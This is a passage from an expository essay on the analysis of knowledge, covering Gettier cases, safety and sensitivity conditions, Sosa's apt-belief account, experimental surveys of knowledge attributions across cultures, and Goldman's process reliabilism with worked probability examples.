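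Zagzebski saw few ways to deal with justified beliefs that are true by luck. Philosophers could make justification guarantee truth, loosen its connection with truth so far that they would accept lucky true beliefs as knowledge, or mention luck in the definition of knowledge. Williamson and others have concluded instead that knowledge cannot be broken down into simpler parts.

### How often luck makes a belief true

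The Ford case shows how the quality of a person's grounds affects the chance of being right by luck. Suppose Smith's evidence gives a 0.9 chance that Jones owns a Ford, and there is an independent 0.01 chance that Brown is in Barcelona. The either-or statement is false only if both parts are false, so the chance that it is true is

1 − (0.1 × 0.99) = 0.901.

The chance that Smith's belief is true is 0.901. Of this, 0.9 is the chance that Jones owns a Ford, as Smith thinks, and 0.001 is the chance that Jones has no Ford but Brown is in Barcelona (0.1 × 0.01). In 1,000 situations like this one, Smith would on average be right about the Ford 900 times, right by luck once and wrong 99 times.

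With weaker evidence, he would be right by luck more often. In the table, Brown's chance stays at 0.01 while the chance that Jones owns a Ford varies.

| Chance that Jones owns a Ford | Chance that the either-or statement is true | Chance that it is true by luck | Lucky share of the true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.004 | 0.66% |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | 0.001 | 0.11% |
| 0.99 | 0.9901 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
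| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If p is the chance that Jones owns a Ford, the chance of being right by luck is (1 − p) × 0.01. That chance shrinks as p rises but reaches zero only when p is 1. Fallibilists must therefore accept that Gettier cases are possible.

The lucky share also depends on facts unrelated to Smith's evidence about the car. If Brown spent half of every year in Barcelona, unknown to Smith, the chance of being right by luck would be 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, out of a total chance of being right of 0.95. More than one in twenty of the true cases would then be lucky, although Smith's evidence about Jones would be no worse.

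### Reasoning from false premises

An obvious repair is to require that a person not infer her belief from anything false. This rules out both of Gettier's cases, but it doesn't obviously rule out James's belief about the dog or Henry's about the barn, because neither man seems to infer anything from a falsehood. One could extend the requirement to tacit assumptions and say that James tacitly assumes that what he sees is a dog. But Henry's matching assumption, that what he sees is a barn, is true. To exclude his belief, one would have to credit him with a further assumption, perhaps that most things nearby that look like barns are barns. If everything a person takes for granted counts as a premise, though, it becomes hard to find anyone with no false premises.

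The requirement may also be too strict. In an example from Ted Warfield, a speaker counts 53 people in the audience and infers that his 100 handouts will be enough. He has miscounted, and there are 52. He still seems to know that he has enough handouts, even though he inferred it from a false belief. Turri, in *Knowledge From Falsehood*, found that people attribute knowledge in such cases while judging the premise to be false.

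*Knowledge Despite Falsehood* defends a more moderate view, accepting that people in such cases have knowledge but arguing that the false premise is not essential to it. In one of its examples, from Peter Klein, a man believes that his secretary told him on Friday about an appointment on Monday, and he infers that he has an appointment on Monday. She actually told him on Thursday, but the mistake makes no difference because he could have relied on the fact that she told him. The speaker's count likewise supports the true claim that there are about 53 people in the room. His conclusion would be false only if there were more than 100, which would mean he had missed at least 48.

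Smith also has some true premises, since Jones has owned Fords for years. But those facts support the statement about Barcelona only by making it likely that Jones owns a Ford now, which is false. The speaker's true premise supports his conclusion without relying on the error. This seems to me the right distinction, and with it, Warfield's example no longer counts against the requirement. The distinction doesn't help with Henry's case, because he has made no error.

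Some philosophers have used these cases against the view that justified belief is knowledge. They argue that the speaker's conclusion is justified, and that a belief inferred from another can be justified only if the other is, so his false belief that there are 53 people must be justified too. Littlejohn, in *Learning from Learning from Our Mistakes*, rejects the second premise. He discusses a girl whose parents tell her that Father Christmas will put presents under the tree, and who infers that there will be presents. If she can get knowledge from a belief that is not knowledge, Littlejohn sees no reason why she couldn't get a justified belief from an unjustified one.

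He also thinks that some supposed examples are not real ones. The physicist Robert Millikan used slightly inaccurate measurements of oil drops to show that electric charge comes in whole multiples of a basic unit. Littlejohn replies that Millikan knew, or should have known, that his figure for the unit was only approximate, so the false claim that it was exact was not his evidence. Littlejohn's replies show that someone who already thinks that justified belief is knowledge can make sense of these cases, but they give nobody else a reason to agree.

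### Sensitivity and safety

Other diagnoses look at what the person would have believed if things had been different. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge requires sensitivity, meaning that the person would not hold the belief if it were false. To apply the test, one imagines the smallest change that would make the belief false and considers whether the person would still hold it. Dharmottara's travellers fail because, without the water under the rock, they would still have seen the mirage and believed there was water. Smith also fails. If Brown had been in Madrid, Smith's statement about Barcelona would have been false, but Smith would still have believed it. The speaker with the handouts passes because he would not have counted 53 people if there had been more than 100 in the room.

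Saul Kripke showed that the test gives odd results about barns. Suppose nobody could have put up a facade where the real barn stands. Without the barn, Henry would have seen an empty field and would not have believed that he saw a barn, so his belief is sensitive. But he seems just as lucky as before. Or suppose that all the facades are green and all the real barns are red, which Henry doesn't know. If he had not been looking at a red barn, he would have been looking at a green facade. He would still have believed that he saw a barn, but not a red one, so only his belief that he sees a red barn is sensitive. If sensitivity were all he needed for knowledge, Henry would know that he sees a red barn without knowing that he sees a barn.

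Keith DeRose raised an objection that most epistemologists find decisive. George can see his hands and knows that he has them. If he had lost them, he would have noticed, so the belief is sensitive. He also believes that he is not a handless victim of a demon who makes him seem to have hands. If that were false, the demon would make sure that he still believed it, so this belief is not sensitive. On Nozick's view, George therefore knows that he has hands but doesn't know that he is not a demon's handless victim. DeRose called statements like this "abominable". A defender of sensitivity can accept them by denying that people always know what they can deduce from their knowledge, but that principle is a lot to give up for a condition that doesn't handle Henry's case.

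Ernest Sosa proposed in 1999 that philosophers replace sensitivity with safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names him, Williamson and Duncan Pritchard as safety's leading defenders. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in every nearby possible situation in which the person holds it. A situation is nearby if little would have to change to bring it about. If there are no demons and there could not easily have been any, George's belief that he is not a demon's victim is safe, and DeRose's objection no longer applies. Smith's belief about Barcelona is unsafe, because Brown could easily have been somewhere else.

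Zagzebski's recipe doesn't work against sensitivity or safety, because both conditions guarantee truth. A false belief is never safe, since the actual situation counts as nearby. A false belief is never sensitive either, since the person holds it even though it is false. An opponent therefore has to find some other kind of counterexample.

Juan Comesaña's example is about a Halloween party. The host has asked Judy to give everyone the same accurate directions to the party. But he doesn't want Michael to find it, so the party will move to another house if Judy sees Michael. A guest nearly comes in a very realistic Michael costume but decides against it. Judy gives the guest directions, and he believes them. He seems to know where the party is, but if he had worn the costume, his belief would have been false.

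Defenders of safety can say that the situation with the costume is too different from the actual one to matter, since Judy would have mistaken the guest for Michael and the party would have moved. *Sosa's Safety Needs Supplementing, Not Saving* (2018) argues instead that the party is no counterexample to the more complicated version of safety that Sosa gave in 2002, but that this version is still not enough for knowledge.

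"Nearby" is vague, and philosophers can be tempted to settle hard cases by first deciding whether the person knows. Williamson openly accepts that one may have to judge whether someone knows in order to tell whether her belief is safe. This fits his view that knowledge has no analysis, but it means that he can't use safety to explain what knowledge is to someone who doesn't already understand it.

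### Harmless luck, harmful luck and risk

If the trouble with Gettier cases is luck, a definition of knowledge could rule it out. Peter Unger gave an early account of this kind in 1968. But a person can be lucky to get her evidence and still gain knowledge from it. Someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and reads it carefully learns a great deal that she would not otherwise have known. She was lucky to get the book, but given that she has it and reads it carefully, it is no accident that what she believes is true. Smith's belief about Barcelona is true by accident even given his evidence and the way he reasoned from it, and only this kind of luck seems to exclude knowledge.

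*Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard, 2020) explains luck in terms of how easily things could have gone otherwise. If a sniper's bullet misses a journalist by inches, she is lucky, because a tiny change in the shot would have killed her. She would not be lucky to avoid being shot if there were no snipers nearby. On this account, luck is different from low probability. Someone who loses a lottery could easily have won, even though winning was very improbable, because only a few balls would have had to fall differently.

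Better odds don't always produce knowledge. Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets and one winner. Before she hears the result, Nadia believes that her ticket has lost, based only on the odds. Her belief has a 0.9999999 chance of being true, but most philosophers would say she doesn't know it yet. She can come to know it by reading the result in a good newspaper, even though newspapers misprint numbers more often than once in ten million. Her ticket could easily have won, whereas a misprint would require several careful people to make mistakes.

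Pritchard used to say that knowledge excludes luck but now prefers to say that it excludes risk, because the older account has a technical problem. If an event is lucky when it could easily have failed to happen, then a true belief is lucky when the person could easily have failed to form a true belief, even by forming no belief at all. Suppose a cautious birdwatcher recognises a kestrel but would have declined to commit herself on many similar days. She could easily have had no belief about the bird, but she still knows what it is. Risk is always the risk of a particular bad outcome, and if that outcome is a false belief, the birdwatcher's caution doesn't prevent her from knowing. Pritchard therefore requires that the person's way of forming the belief could not easily have led her to a false one.

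Focusing on the person's method also explains how a mathematical belief can be true by luck. A child who does sums by tossing a coin may come to believe that two plus two is four. That belief could not have been false, so it is safe by the simple definition, but her method could easily have given her a false answer to this sum or another.

Pritchard's condition is still a form of safety, so Comesaña's party example is a problem for it too. To decide how risky a method is, we have to hold some features of the situation fixed and let others vary. If we hold fixed that the guest arrives without the costume, he runs almost no risk of error. But if we hold fixed that Henry is looking at this particular barn, Henry runs almost no risk either. A defender who says that the guest knows and Henry doesn't must explain why we should hold fixed what the guest is wearing but not where Henry is looking.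 Otherwise, we can make the condition fit whichever verdict we already prefer.

### The archer

Sosa also developed a different account, which concerns why a belief is true rather than how easily it could have been false. He compares a believer to an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shoots it skilfully, and apt if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. For example, one gust of wind might blow a skilful shot off course and a second might blow it back, so that it hits the target because of the wind.

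For Sosa, a belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if the person forms it skilfully, and apt if it is true because of that skill. He identifies knowledge with apt belief. The misleading evidence about the Ford is like the first gust, and Brown's being in Barcelona is like the second. Smith reasoned well, but that isn't why his belief was true. The same goes for James and for Zagzebski's Mary. The account also seems to give the right result about Comesaña's guest, who got the location right by sensibly following good directions. He nearly wore another costume, but that doesn't change why he was right.

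Henry is the difficult case because his belief looks apt. He used his eyes, in good light, to recognise a real barn, and he was right, so he should know that he is looking at a barn. Sosa's followers have replied that Henry lacks the ability to recognise barns while he is in this county, or that he has the ability but owes his success more to luck than to using it. Both replies make his knowledge depend on facades he isn't looking at, so each needs a rule for how close the facades must be. Few people would think that facades in the next county matter, and it is not clear why those around the next bend should.

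Sosa accepts that Henry knows, and explains the feeling that something is missing by saying that Henry lacks a further, more valuable state, which he calls reflective knowledge. I find this more plausible than it may sound. Egré, Marty and Renne (2014), in *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief*, remark that philosophers' intuitions about the barns are notoriously less stable than those about Gettier's own cases. An account that explains Gettier's cases but conflicts with an unstable intuition about barns may be better than one that fits both only because its main term is vague.

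### True justified belief and correctly justified belief

Smith's belief is true and he has a justification for it, but one might say he lacks a correct justification. Logicians have precisely defined the difference between having a justification and having a correct one.

Egré and colleagues use r to stand for a reason. They write r:P for "r is a reason to believe P" and Br for "the person believes that r is an adequate reason". The letter r on its own means that the reason really is adequate. They don't define adequacy, but they require that an adequate reason support only truths. They can then distinguish two things that "justified true belief" might mean:

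- r:P and Br and P. The person accepts a reason for P, and P is true.
- r:P and Br and r. The person accepts a reason for P, and the reason is adequate.

The second sense implies the first, because whatever an adequate reason supports is true, but the first does not imply the second. In the Ford case, Smith's reason supports the claim that Jones owns a Ford, so it also supports the either-or statement that follows from that claim. Since Jones has no Ford, the reason supports a falsehood and can't be adequate. The either-or statement is still true, so Smith has a justified true belief in the first sense but not in the second. Egré and colleagues suggest that knowledge is justified true belief in the second sense.

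In *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)*, Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025) similarly distinguish true justified belief from "correctly justified belief", which they take to be knowledge. They represent a claim by the set of possible situations in which it is true. A person's justification for a claim is a piece of evidence that fits with all her other evidence and is true only in situations where the claim is true. For her to know the claim, that evidence must also be true in the actual situation.

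The Ford case has four possible situations, depending on whether Jones owns a Ford and whether Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's justification, that Jones owns a Ford, is true in two of them. His conclusion, that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, is true in those two and in a third, where Jones has no Ford but Brown is in Barcelona. The third situation is the actual one, so Smith's conclusion is true even though his justification is false. In the numerical example, his justification had a probability of 0.9 and his conclusion 0.901, and the difference of 0.001 is the probability of the third situation.

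A person may also have several reasons for the same belief, some adequate and some not. Egré and colleagues discuss an example in which someone with excellent eyesight sees a distant figure who can only be Tweedledee or Tweedledum. A friend has told her that Tweedledum is abroad, so she concludes that it is Tweedledee, but it is Tweedledum. Egré and colleagues are inclined to say that she still knows it is one or the other, because if she found out that her friend was wrong, she could still rely on her eyes. They admit that this is harder to accept when the bad reasons greatly outnumber the good one, as when someone has one adequate reason and nineteen mistaken ones to think that a department of twenty people includes a logician. They suggest that one adequate reason may be enough for knowledge, but that a person whose reasons are all adequate has something better, which they call robust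 knowledge.

The two formal accounts can differ on whether Henry knows that he is looking at a barn. If his evidence is that the thing in front of him is a barn, then his evidence is true, and he knows on Baltag and colleagues' definition. Egré and colleagues can say that he doesn't. His reason is that the thing looks like a barn, and the same reason would have supported a falsehood if he had looked at a facade. They take this to show that his reason need not be adequate, even though it has led him to nothing false. They can say this because they left "adequate" undefined, and they concede that a full definition might depend on the idea of knowledge.

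## How people judge lucky and mistaken beliefs

Philosophers usually test a definition of knowledge against their own judgments about stories like Henry's. Since 2001, researchers have also shown such stories to people without training in philosophy. In most of these studies, participants judge whether the character knows something or only believes it, and in some they also judge whether the belief was reasonable.

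### The stolen Buick

In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) gave students at Rutgers University a story about a man called Bob. His friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so he thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone stole the Buick and that Jill now drives a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes" that Jill drives an American car.

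| Students' background | Number of students | Said that Bob really knows |
|---|---|---|
| Western (European ancestry) | 66 | 17 (26%) |
| East Asian | 23 | 13 (57%) |
| Indian subcontinent | 23 | 14 (61%) |

Weinberg and colleagues had expected the East Asian and Western groups to differ because earlier experiments suggested that East Asians classify things more by similarity and Westerners more by cause. Bob's belief resembles ordinary knowledge but has a faulty cause. The researchers had no such theory about students from the Indian subcontinent.

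The groups were small. The East Asian group had only 23 students, so the share of similar students who would say that Bob knows could plausibly be between about 37 and 74 per cent. The study also had no version in which Jill kept her Buick, so nobody can tell how many students would have denied that Bob knew even in that case.

Western and East Asian students largely agreed that a plain lucky guess is not knowledge. In the example, Dave sometimes gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, and the feeling is right about half the time. One time when he has the feeling, the coin does land heads. Only 2 of 61 Western students and none of 8 East Asian students said he knew it would.

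Kim and Yuan repeated the Buick study in 2015. FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their study as a failed replication because it found no evidence of a cultural difference. Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015), in *Gettier Across Cultures*, found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States denied that some justified true beliefs were knowledge. Stich had also co-written the original paper. The evidence for a cultural divide over Gettier cases is now weak, although agreement about a few stories doesn't guarantee agreement about all of them.

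### Which kinds of luck matter

In a 2012 study, the psychologists Starmans and Friedman asked participants about Katie, who leaves her pen on the coffee table and takes a shower. One burglar steals the pen, and another absent-mindedly leaves an identical one in its place. Katie's belief that there is a pen on the table is justified but true only by luck, yet 69 per cent of participants said that she really knew it.

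Nagel, San Juan and Mar reported in 2013 that people attributed knowledge less often in Gettier cases than in ordinary ones. Starmans and Friedman objected that the questions had pushed participants towards denying knowledge (Hall, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024, *Registered Replication Report*). One answer option was that the character only feels as if she knows but doesn't actually know.

Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015), in *Knowledge and Luck*, suspected that results conflicted because the stories contained different kinds of luck. In their first experiment, 135 people in the United States read about Darrel, an ecologist. Through his binoculars he sees a bushy-tailed animal with red markings and records that there is at least one red speckled ground squirrel in Zone 3. The story had three endings:

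- The animal is a squirrel, and there are no lookalikes. 81 per cent said that Darrel knew.
- The animal is a squirrel, but prairie dogs with the same markings have invaded the park. 67 per cent said that he knew.
- The animal is one of the prairie dogs. 16 per cent said that he knew.

In the second ending, Darrel is in much the same position as Henry among the barn facades. The difference between 81 and 67 per cent was not statistically significant, and Turri and colleagues concluded that a threat that fails does not significantly affect whether people attribute knowledge.

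In the second experiment, with 141 people, Darrel walks back to camp and tells a colleague that there is a squirrel in the zone. If the squirrel he saw was still there, 88 per cent said that he knew there was one in the zone. If it had left and another had arrived, 66 per cent said so. If he had mistaken a prairie dog for a squirrel, but a squirrel happened to move in while he was walking back, only 23 per cent did. The last version is the closest to Gettier's own cases, because Darrel starts with a false belief about what he saw.

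A third experiment, with 576 people, varied the replacement squirrel. When it was another female in the same valley, 54 per cent attributed knowledge, compared with 42 per cent when it was a male hibernating on the far side of the zone. The first story was almost identical to the one that had produced 66 per cent before, and Turri and colleagues could suggest only chance or a difference between the samples to explain the drop.

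The last experiment tested all these factors together on 813 people. In its scenario, Emma buys a stone from a shop's diamond display, puts it in her pocket and leaves, believing that she has a diamond in her pocket.

| What happened | Said that Emma knew |
|---|---|
| The stone was a diamond, and nothing else happened. | 90% |
| It was a diamond, and a thief tried to steal it but failed. | 83% |
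| It was a diamond. A thief stole it, but someone slipped another diamond into her pocket. | 55% |
| It was a diamond. A thief stole it, but her grandmother had long ago sewn one into the pocket. | 39% |
| It was a fake. A thief stole it, but someone slipped a diamond into her pocket. | 38% |
| It was a fake. A thief stole it, but her grandmother had long ago sewn a diamond into the pocket. | 19% |
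| It was a fake, and nothing else happened. | 12% |

The figure starts at 55 per cent. It falls by 17 points if the first stone is a fake, by 16 if the replacement is an unexpected heirloom, and by 36 if both are true. People therefore seem to weigh several features of a story instead of applying one rule that luck excludes knowledge.

It is hard to see why the resemblance between the two diamonds should matter. On Sosa's account, for example, Emma's skill does not explain her true belief in either case. Turri and colleagues had suspected that people are more likely to notice a replacement when it is unusual. If so, some of the people who said that Emma knew may have overlooked the luck.

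### The replication in 19 regions

Hall and colleagues repeated the first squirrel experiment with more than 4,700 people in 19 countries and territories. They had excluded almost half of those who completed the survey, mostly for wrong answers to questions about what happened in the stories. They added a story in which Gerald sees a barn among facades and another in which Emma picks a diamond from among fakes. Each participant read all three stories, each with a different kind of ending. Most answered on a sliding scale, and Hall and colleagues converted those answers into "knows" or "only believes".

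| Story | Ordinary true belief | True belief among lookalikes | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel's squirrel | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald's barn | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma's diamond | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| All three | 57% | 43% | 18% |

People attributed knowledge less often when there were lookalikes, a statistically significant difference in every story. This contradicts the earlier conclusion about failed threats but is consistent with the earlier data. The gap in Darrel's case was 14 points in the first study and 11 in the replication, and 135 participants were too few to distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

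The effect is small, since people attributed knowledge to the lucky characters about three-quarters as often as to the ordinary ones. But all three stories resemble the barn case, which philosophers also disagree about. When Darrel had mistaken a prairie dog for a squirrel, more than three-quarters of participants denied that he knew. Ordinary people seem to agree with philosophers most about the cases that philosophers themselves agree on.

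In the replication, participants denied knowledge in 43 per cent of their answers about ordinary justified true beliefs. In Emma's case, which was one of these, only 35 per cent said that she knew, compared with 90 per cent in the ordinary version of the 2015 story. The two studies used different stories and questions, so a single percentage, without a comparison, is weak evidence of whether people count a certain kind of belief as knowledge.

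Participants also said whether the character succeeded through luck or ability. They chose luck in 66 per cent of the lookalike cases and 45 per cent of the ordinary ones. Among those who chose luck, 31 per cent attributed knowledge to the character in the lookalike cases and 38 per cent in the ordinary ones. Among those who chose ability, the figures were 66 and 73 per cent. In both groups, the gap between lookalike and ordinary cases was seven points, about half the overall gap of 14. The rest arises because more people saw luck in the lookalike cases, and people who saw luck attributed knowledge less often.

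### Judging reasoning by its result

Both studies also asked whether it was reasonable for the character to hold the belief. In the first squirrel experiment, 98 per cent said yes in the ordinary case, 94 per cent when there were lookalikes and 87 per cent when Darrel was wrong. These differences were not significant. In the much larger replication, the figures were 95, 93 and 90 per cent, and the differences were significant.

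Comparing the last two figures is the fairest test of whether a mistake makes a belief seem less reasonable, because the prairie dogs are in the park in both versions of Darrel's story and only the animal in front of him differs. The gap was three points for all three stories together, five for Darrel's and three for Gerald's, with no significant gap for Emma's. Participants had just answered a question about what the character was really looking at, so few can have forgotten who was wrong.

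On this evidence, people distinguish a mistaken belief from an unreasonable one. This fits fallibilism, but it doesn't refute the view that only true beliefs are justified, because Littlejohn could say that participants were judging whether Darrel had a good excuse.

Other experiments have found that outcomes matter more to people's judgments. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described other people's medical decisions and gambles to students, along with everything the decision-maker knew at the time. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well, even though those who were asked said the outcome should not count. Turri argued in 2016 that truth also strongly affects how people evaluate beliefs, and that few people outside philosophy assume that two people with the same evidence must be equally justified.

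The wording may explain part of the disagreement. Nearly everyone will agree that an understandable mistake is "reasonable", so there are few people left who would say so only if the belief were true. A scale for the quality of someone's thinking can pick up smaller differences. In real life, it can make sense to think worse of a decision after a bad result, because the result may be evidence that the person overlooked something. Baron and Hershey's students did not have this reason, because they already had all the information.

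### What these judgements can show

Weinberg and colleagues wanted to challenge a common method in epistemology, in which philosophers use intuitions, meaning spontaneous judgements about particular cases, to work out how people ought to form beliefs. If two cultures have different intuitions, the method will produce different standards for each, and neither culture has an obvious reason to prefer its own. They thought it preposterous that rich and poor people should need different standards. They considered the reply that reflection and discussion would lead the groups to agree, but said nobody had shown this.

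The later cross-cultural studies remove much of this argument's support for Gettier cases. Nagel (2012), in *Defending the Evidential Value of Epistemic Intuitions*, adds that both Western and Eastern philosophers have used intuitions about cases for centuries. Dharmottara's story of the mirage would be surprising if the verdict on Gettier cases were only a habit of modern English-speaking philosophers.

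Intuitions can be unreliable even if every culture shares them. Stich, replying to Nagel, quotes her description of the worry that they may be unstable within one person as well as between groups. *Gettierized Knobe Effects* (2013) reports that people are more likely to say the character in a familiar Gettier case has knowledge when the character is doing something harmful or blameworthy. Blame has no obvious bearing on whether a belief is true or well supported, so either knowledge depends on something that most definitions leave out, or people's disapproval distorts their judgement.

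Philosophers draw different conclusions from such doubts. According to Talbot, Robert Cummins considers intuitions useless as evidence, partly because they may be inaccurate, while George Bealer and Laurence BonJour think philosophy cannot do without them. Hilary Kornblith objects that we can only learn about our own concepts from them. Surveys are still a sensible way to find out what people mean by "knowledge". But Kornblith's objection is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn from intuitions whether justified beliefs are usually true, since that depends on how often good evidence leads people to the right answer.

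Some philosophers deny that they rely on intuitions. *Who Needs Intuitions?* argues that this reply would not answer every experimental criticism, because one kind doesn't depend on what role intuitions play in philosophy. A philosopher can still defend Gettier's verdict by arguing that Smith's evidence has nothing to do with what makes his belief true. A survey could not refute that argument, but it could show that fewer people find the argument convincing than philosophers had assumed.

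### Conflicting intuitions in one person

The philosopher Joshua Knobe argued in 2026 that a single person often has intuitions that pull her towards opposite answers (quoted in Justin Weinberg's *Where Intuitions Conflict*, 2026). On his view, when 55 per cent of participants say that Emma knows and 45 per cent say that she doesn't, it may be a mistake to conclude that there are two groups of people with different intuitions. A good theory would then have to explain why people feel torn, as well as why they answer as they do. Knobe's examples include free will, causation and personal identity, but the idea could apply to knowledge too.

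The replication offers some indirect support. If people disagreed because some are generally stricter about knowledge than others, some participants should have attributed knowledge more readily across all three stories. Hall and colleagues found almost no such difference. But each person read only one story with a lucky true belief, so the study could not detect people who are strict only about luck. Fewer than 3 per cent of answers on the sliding scale fell near the middle. This is weak evidence against Knobe, because someone can feel torn and still give a firm answer. A better test would ask participants to rate their agreement with two separate statements, that the character knows and that she doesn't.

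Knobe also asks whether both intuitions could be correct in different senses. Sosa's distinction between knowledge and reflective knowledge already allows this in Henry's case. It is harder to find a plausible sense in which Smith knows that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. He does know it if knowledge is just true belief, but almost none of the Rutgers students can have been using the word that way, since almost all of them denied that Dave knew how his coin would land.

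## Whether justified beliefs are true more often than unjustified ones

Surveys can show which beliefs people call reasonable, but not how often reasonable beliefs turn out to be true. On the view that only true beliefs are justified, there is nothing to find out. For fallibilists, the idea that justification leads to truth could mean at least three things:

- Each justified belief is probably true.
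- Most justified beliefs are true.
- On the same questions, justified beliefs are true more often than unjustified ones. (Call this the comparative claim.)

Justified beliefs can be mostly false and still be true more often than unjustified ones. For example, a doctor who sees only patients with obscure diseases might get most of her justified diagnoses wrong and still be right far more often than someone who guesses.

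The claim that justified beliefs are true more often than unjustified ones has to compare beliefs about the same questions, because some questions are much easier than others. Suppose it rains on 3 days in 100 in Cairo and on 60 in 100 in Bergen, Norway. Because of a lucky charm, a man believes every evening that tomorrow will be dry. In each city, a meteorologist with good data is right more often than he is. But she spends most of her time in Bergen, where people need forecasts, and he spends most of his in Cairo, so he may be right more often overall.

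| | Right in Bergen | Right in Cairo | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorologist | 720 of 900 (80%) | 99 of 100 (99%) | 819 of 1,000 (82%) |
| Man with the charm | 40 of 100 (40%) | 873 of 900 (97%) | 913 of 1,000 (91%) |

Overall, his unjustified beliefs are true more often than her justified ones, only because he has easier questions. (Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.)

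### What "probably true" could mean

The simplest way to connect justification with truth is to say that a person is justified in believing something if and only if it is probable enough. In *Externalism*, Pollock and Cruz (1999) call this the simple rule and argue that no kind of probability makes it work.

If "probable" means "well supported by the evidence", the rule is true but trivial. It could instead refer to the odds at which it would be sensible to bet, but Pollock and Cruz doubt that there is always one correct set of odds. Suppose someone holds a ticket in each of two lotteries, one with 100 tickets and the other with 1,000, and doesn't know which is which. Pollock and Cruz think that person could reasonably bet at several different odds. Statistics about similar cases give more definite numbers, but someone has to choose which cases count as similar. The chance we should assign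 to Jamie having an accident on the way home depends on whether we are justified in believing that he is drunk, so this kind of probability presupposes justification. "Probable" could also refer to a physical tendency of the world. But if the past completely determines the future, every such probability is 0 or 1, and only true beliefs would be justified.

Pollock and Cruz also object to how the rule uses probability. Every logical truth has a probability of 1, but nobody is justified in believing a complicated one before working it out or hearing it from someone reliable. The rule also fails when someone has to combine many beliefs. An engineer may need 100 independent pieces of information to calculate the size of a girder. If each has a probability of 0.99, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Pollock and Cruz conclude that nobody could build bridges under the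 simple rule, because the engineer would not be justified in believing all the information together.

The bridge example is less convincing than the others. Engineers add safety margins, so the girder can be strong enough even if several of the figures are slightly wrong. The engineer needs the bridge to be very likely to stand, and it can be even if some of her information is probably not exactly right.

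These objections are reasons not to define justification as probability, but we can still count how often beliefs held on certain grounds are true. The count gives a frequency for a group of beliefs, so to apply it to one belief we have to decide which group that belief belongs to.

### Process reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman grouped beliefs by how they come about. He wanted to explain why people count some beliefs as justified, and to do so without terms that already involve justification, such as "good reason". He first considered theories that ignore what causes a belief. One such theory counts a belief as justified if the person cannot doubt it. But during the Watergate scandal, someone dazzled by the presidency might have been unable to doubt Nixon's honesty, whatever the evidence.

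Another theory counts a belief as justified if holding it guarantees its truth. In Goldman's counterexample, Humperdink studies logic with the untrustworthy Elmer Fraud, who teaches him that any "either-or" statement with at least 40 parts is very probably true. Humperdink applies this rule to a statement whose seventh part is "I exist". He could not believe the statement without existing, so his belief is bound to be true. But he hasn't noticed this and is relying on a bad rule, so his belief is unjustified.

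Goldman proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, a theory called process reliabilism. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection produce justified beliefs, which are generally true, while wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs and often lead to error. The theory also explains why justification comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards away is better justified in believing it is a goat than someone who glimpses it in the distance, and beliefs formed from clear views are true more often.

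Goldman did not say exactly how reliable a process must be, since he thought the ordinary idea of justification is vague on this point. But he did not require perfection, so his theory allows justified false beliefs.

Goldman gave reasoning a separate condition because even good reasoning can produce false beliefs from false premises. He called a process conditionally reliable if it usually produces true beliefs when it starts from true ones. On his theory, a belief reached by reasoning is justified if the reasoning is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it started from were justified. Justification therefore depends on a belief's whole history, so someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence and has since forgotten the evidence can still be justified in believing it.

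Goldman added another condition because of an imagined case in which Jones's parents tell him, falsely, that his memories of being seven are not real. Jones has excellent reason to trust them but goes on believing the memories, which are accurate. Goldman thought these beliefs unjustified, because Jones would have given them up if he had used his evidence properly.

This theory makes the link between justification and truth hold almost by definition, but a long chain of reliable inferences can still end in a belief that is probably false. Suppose someone starts from a belief with a 0.9 chance of being true and makes ten inferences in a row. Each inference leads from a true belief to a true belief 90 per cent of the time, and false beliefs lead only to false ones. The last belief has a 0.9¹¹ chance of being true, or about 0.31, although every step was reliable enough for justification. Goldman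 mentioned this kind of problem in a footnote and replied that he was describing the ordinary idea of justification, which people had formed without noticing the problem.

The definition also doesn't settle whether justified beliefs are true more often than unjustified ones. A process that is unreliable overall can do very well on easy questions, as the lucky charm did in Cairo. We also need evidence to find out which processes are reliable.

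### Which process produced the belief?

Critics have described reliable beliefs that seem unjustified and unreliable ones that seem justified. But reliabilists must identify the process behind each belief before they can say what their theory implies about such cases. Conee and Feldman (1998) argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that reliabilists have no good way to identify that process.

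Their example is a woman who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so any success rate has to belong to a type of process, which can occur many times. Her process was an instance of vision, of judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and, because she was looking through glass, of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. People who attempt the last are usually wrong, since most solid obstructions aren't transparent. The theory needs to say which of these types determines whether she is justified.

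Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle, so that philosophers can't pick whichever type gives the verdict they want. Its verdicts must be plausible, and it must really be about reliability. A theory with only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would give plausible verdicts, but reliability would contribute nothing to them.

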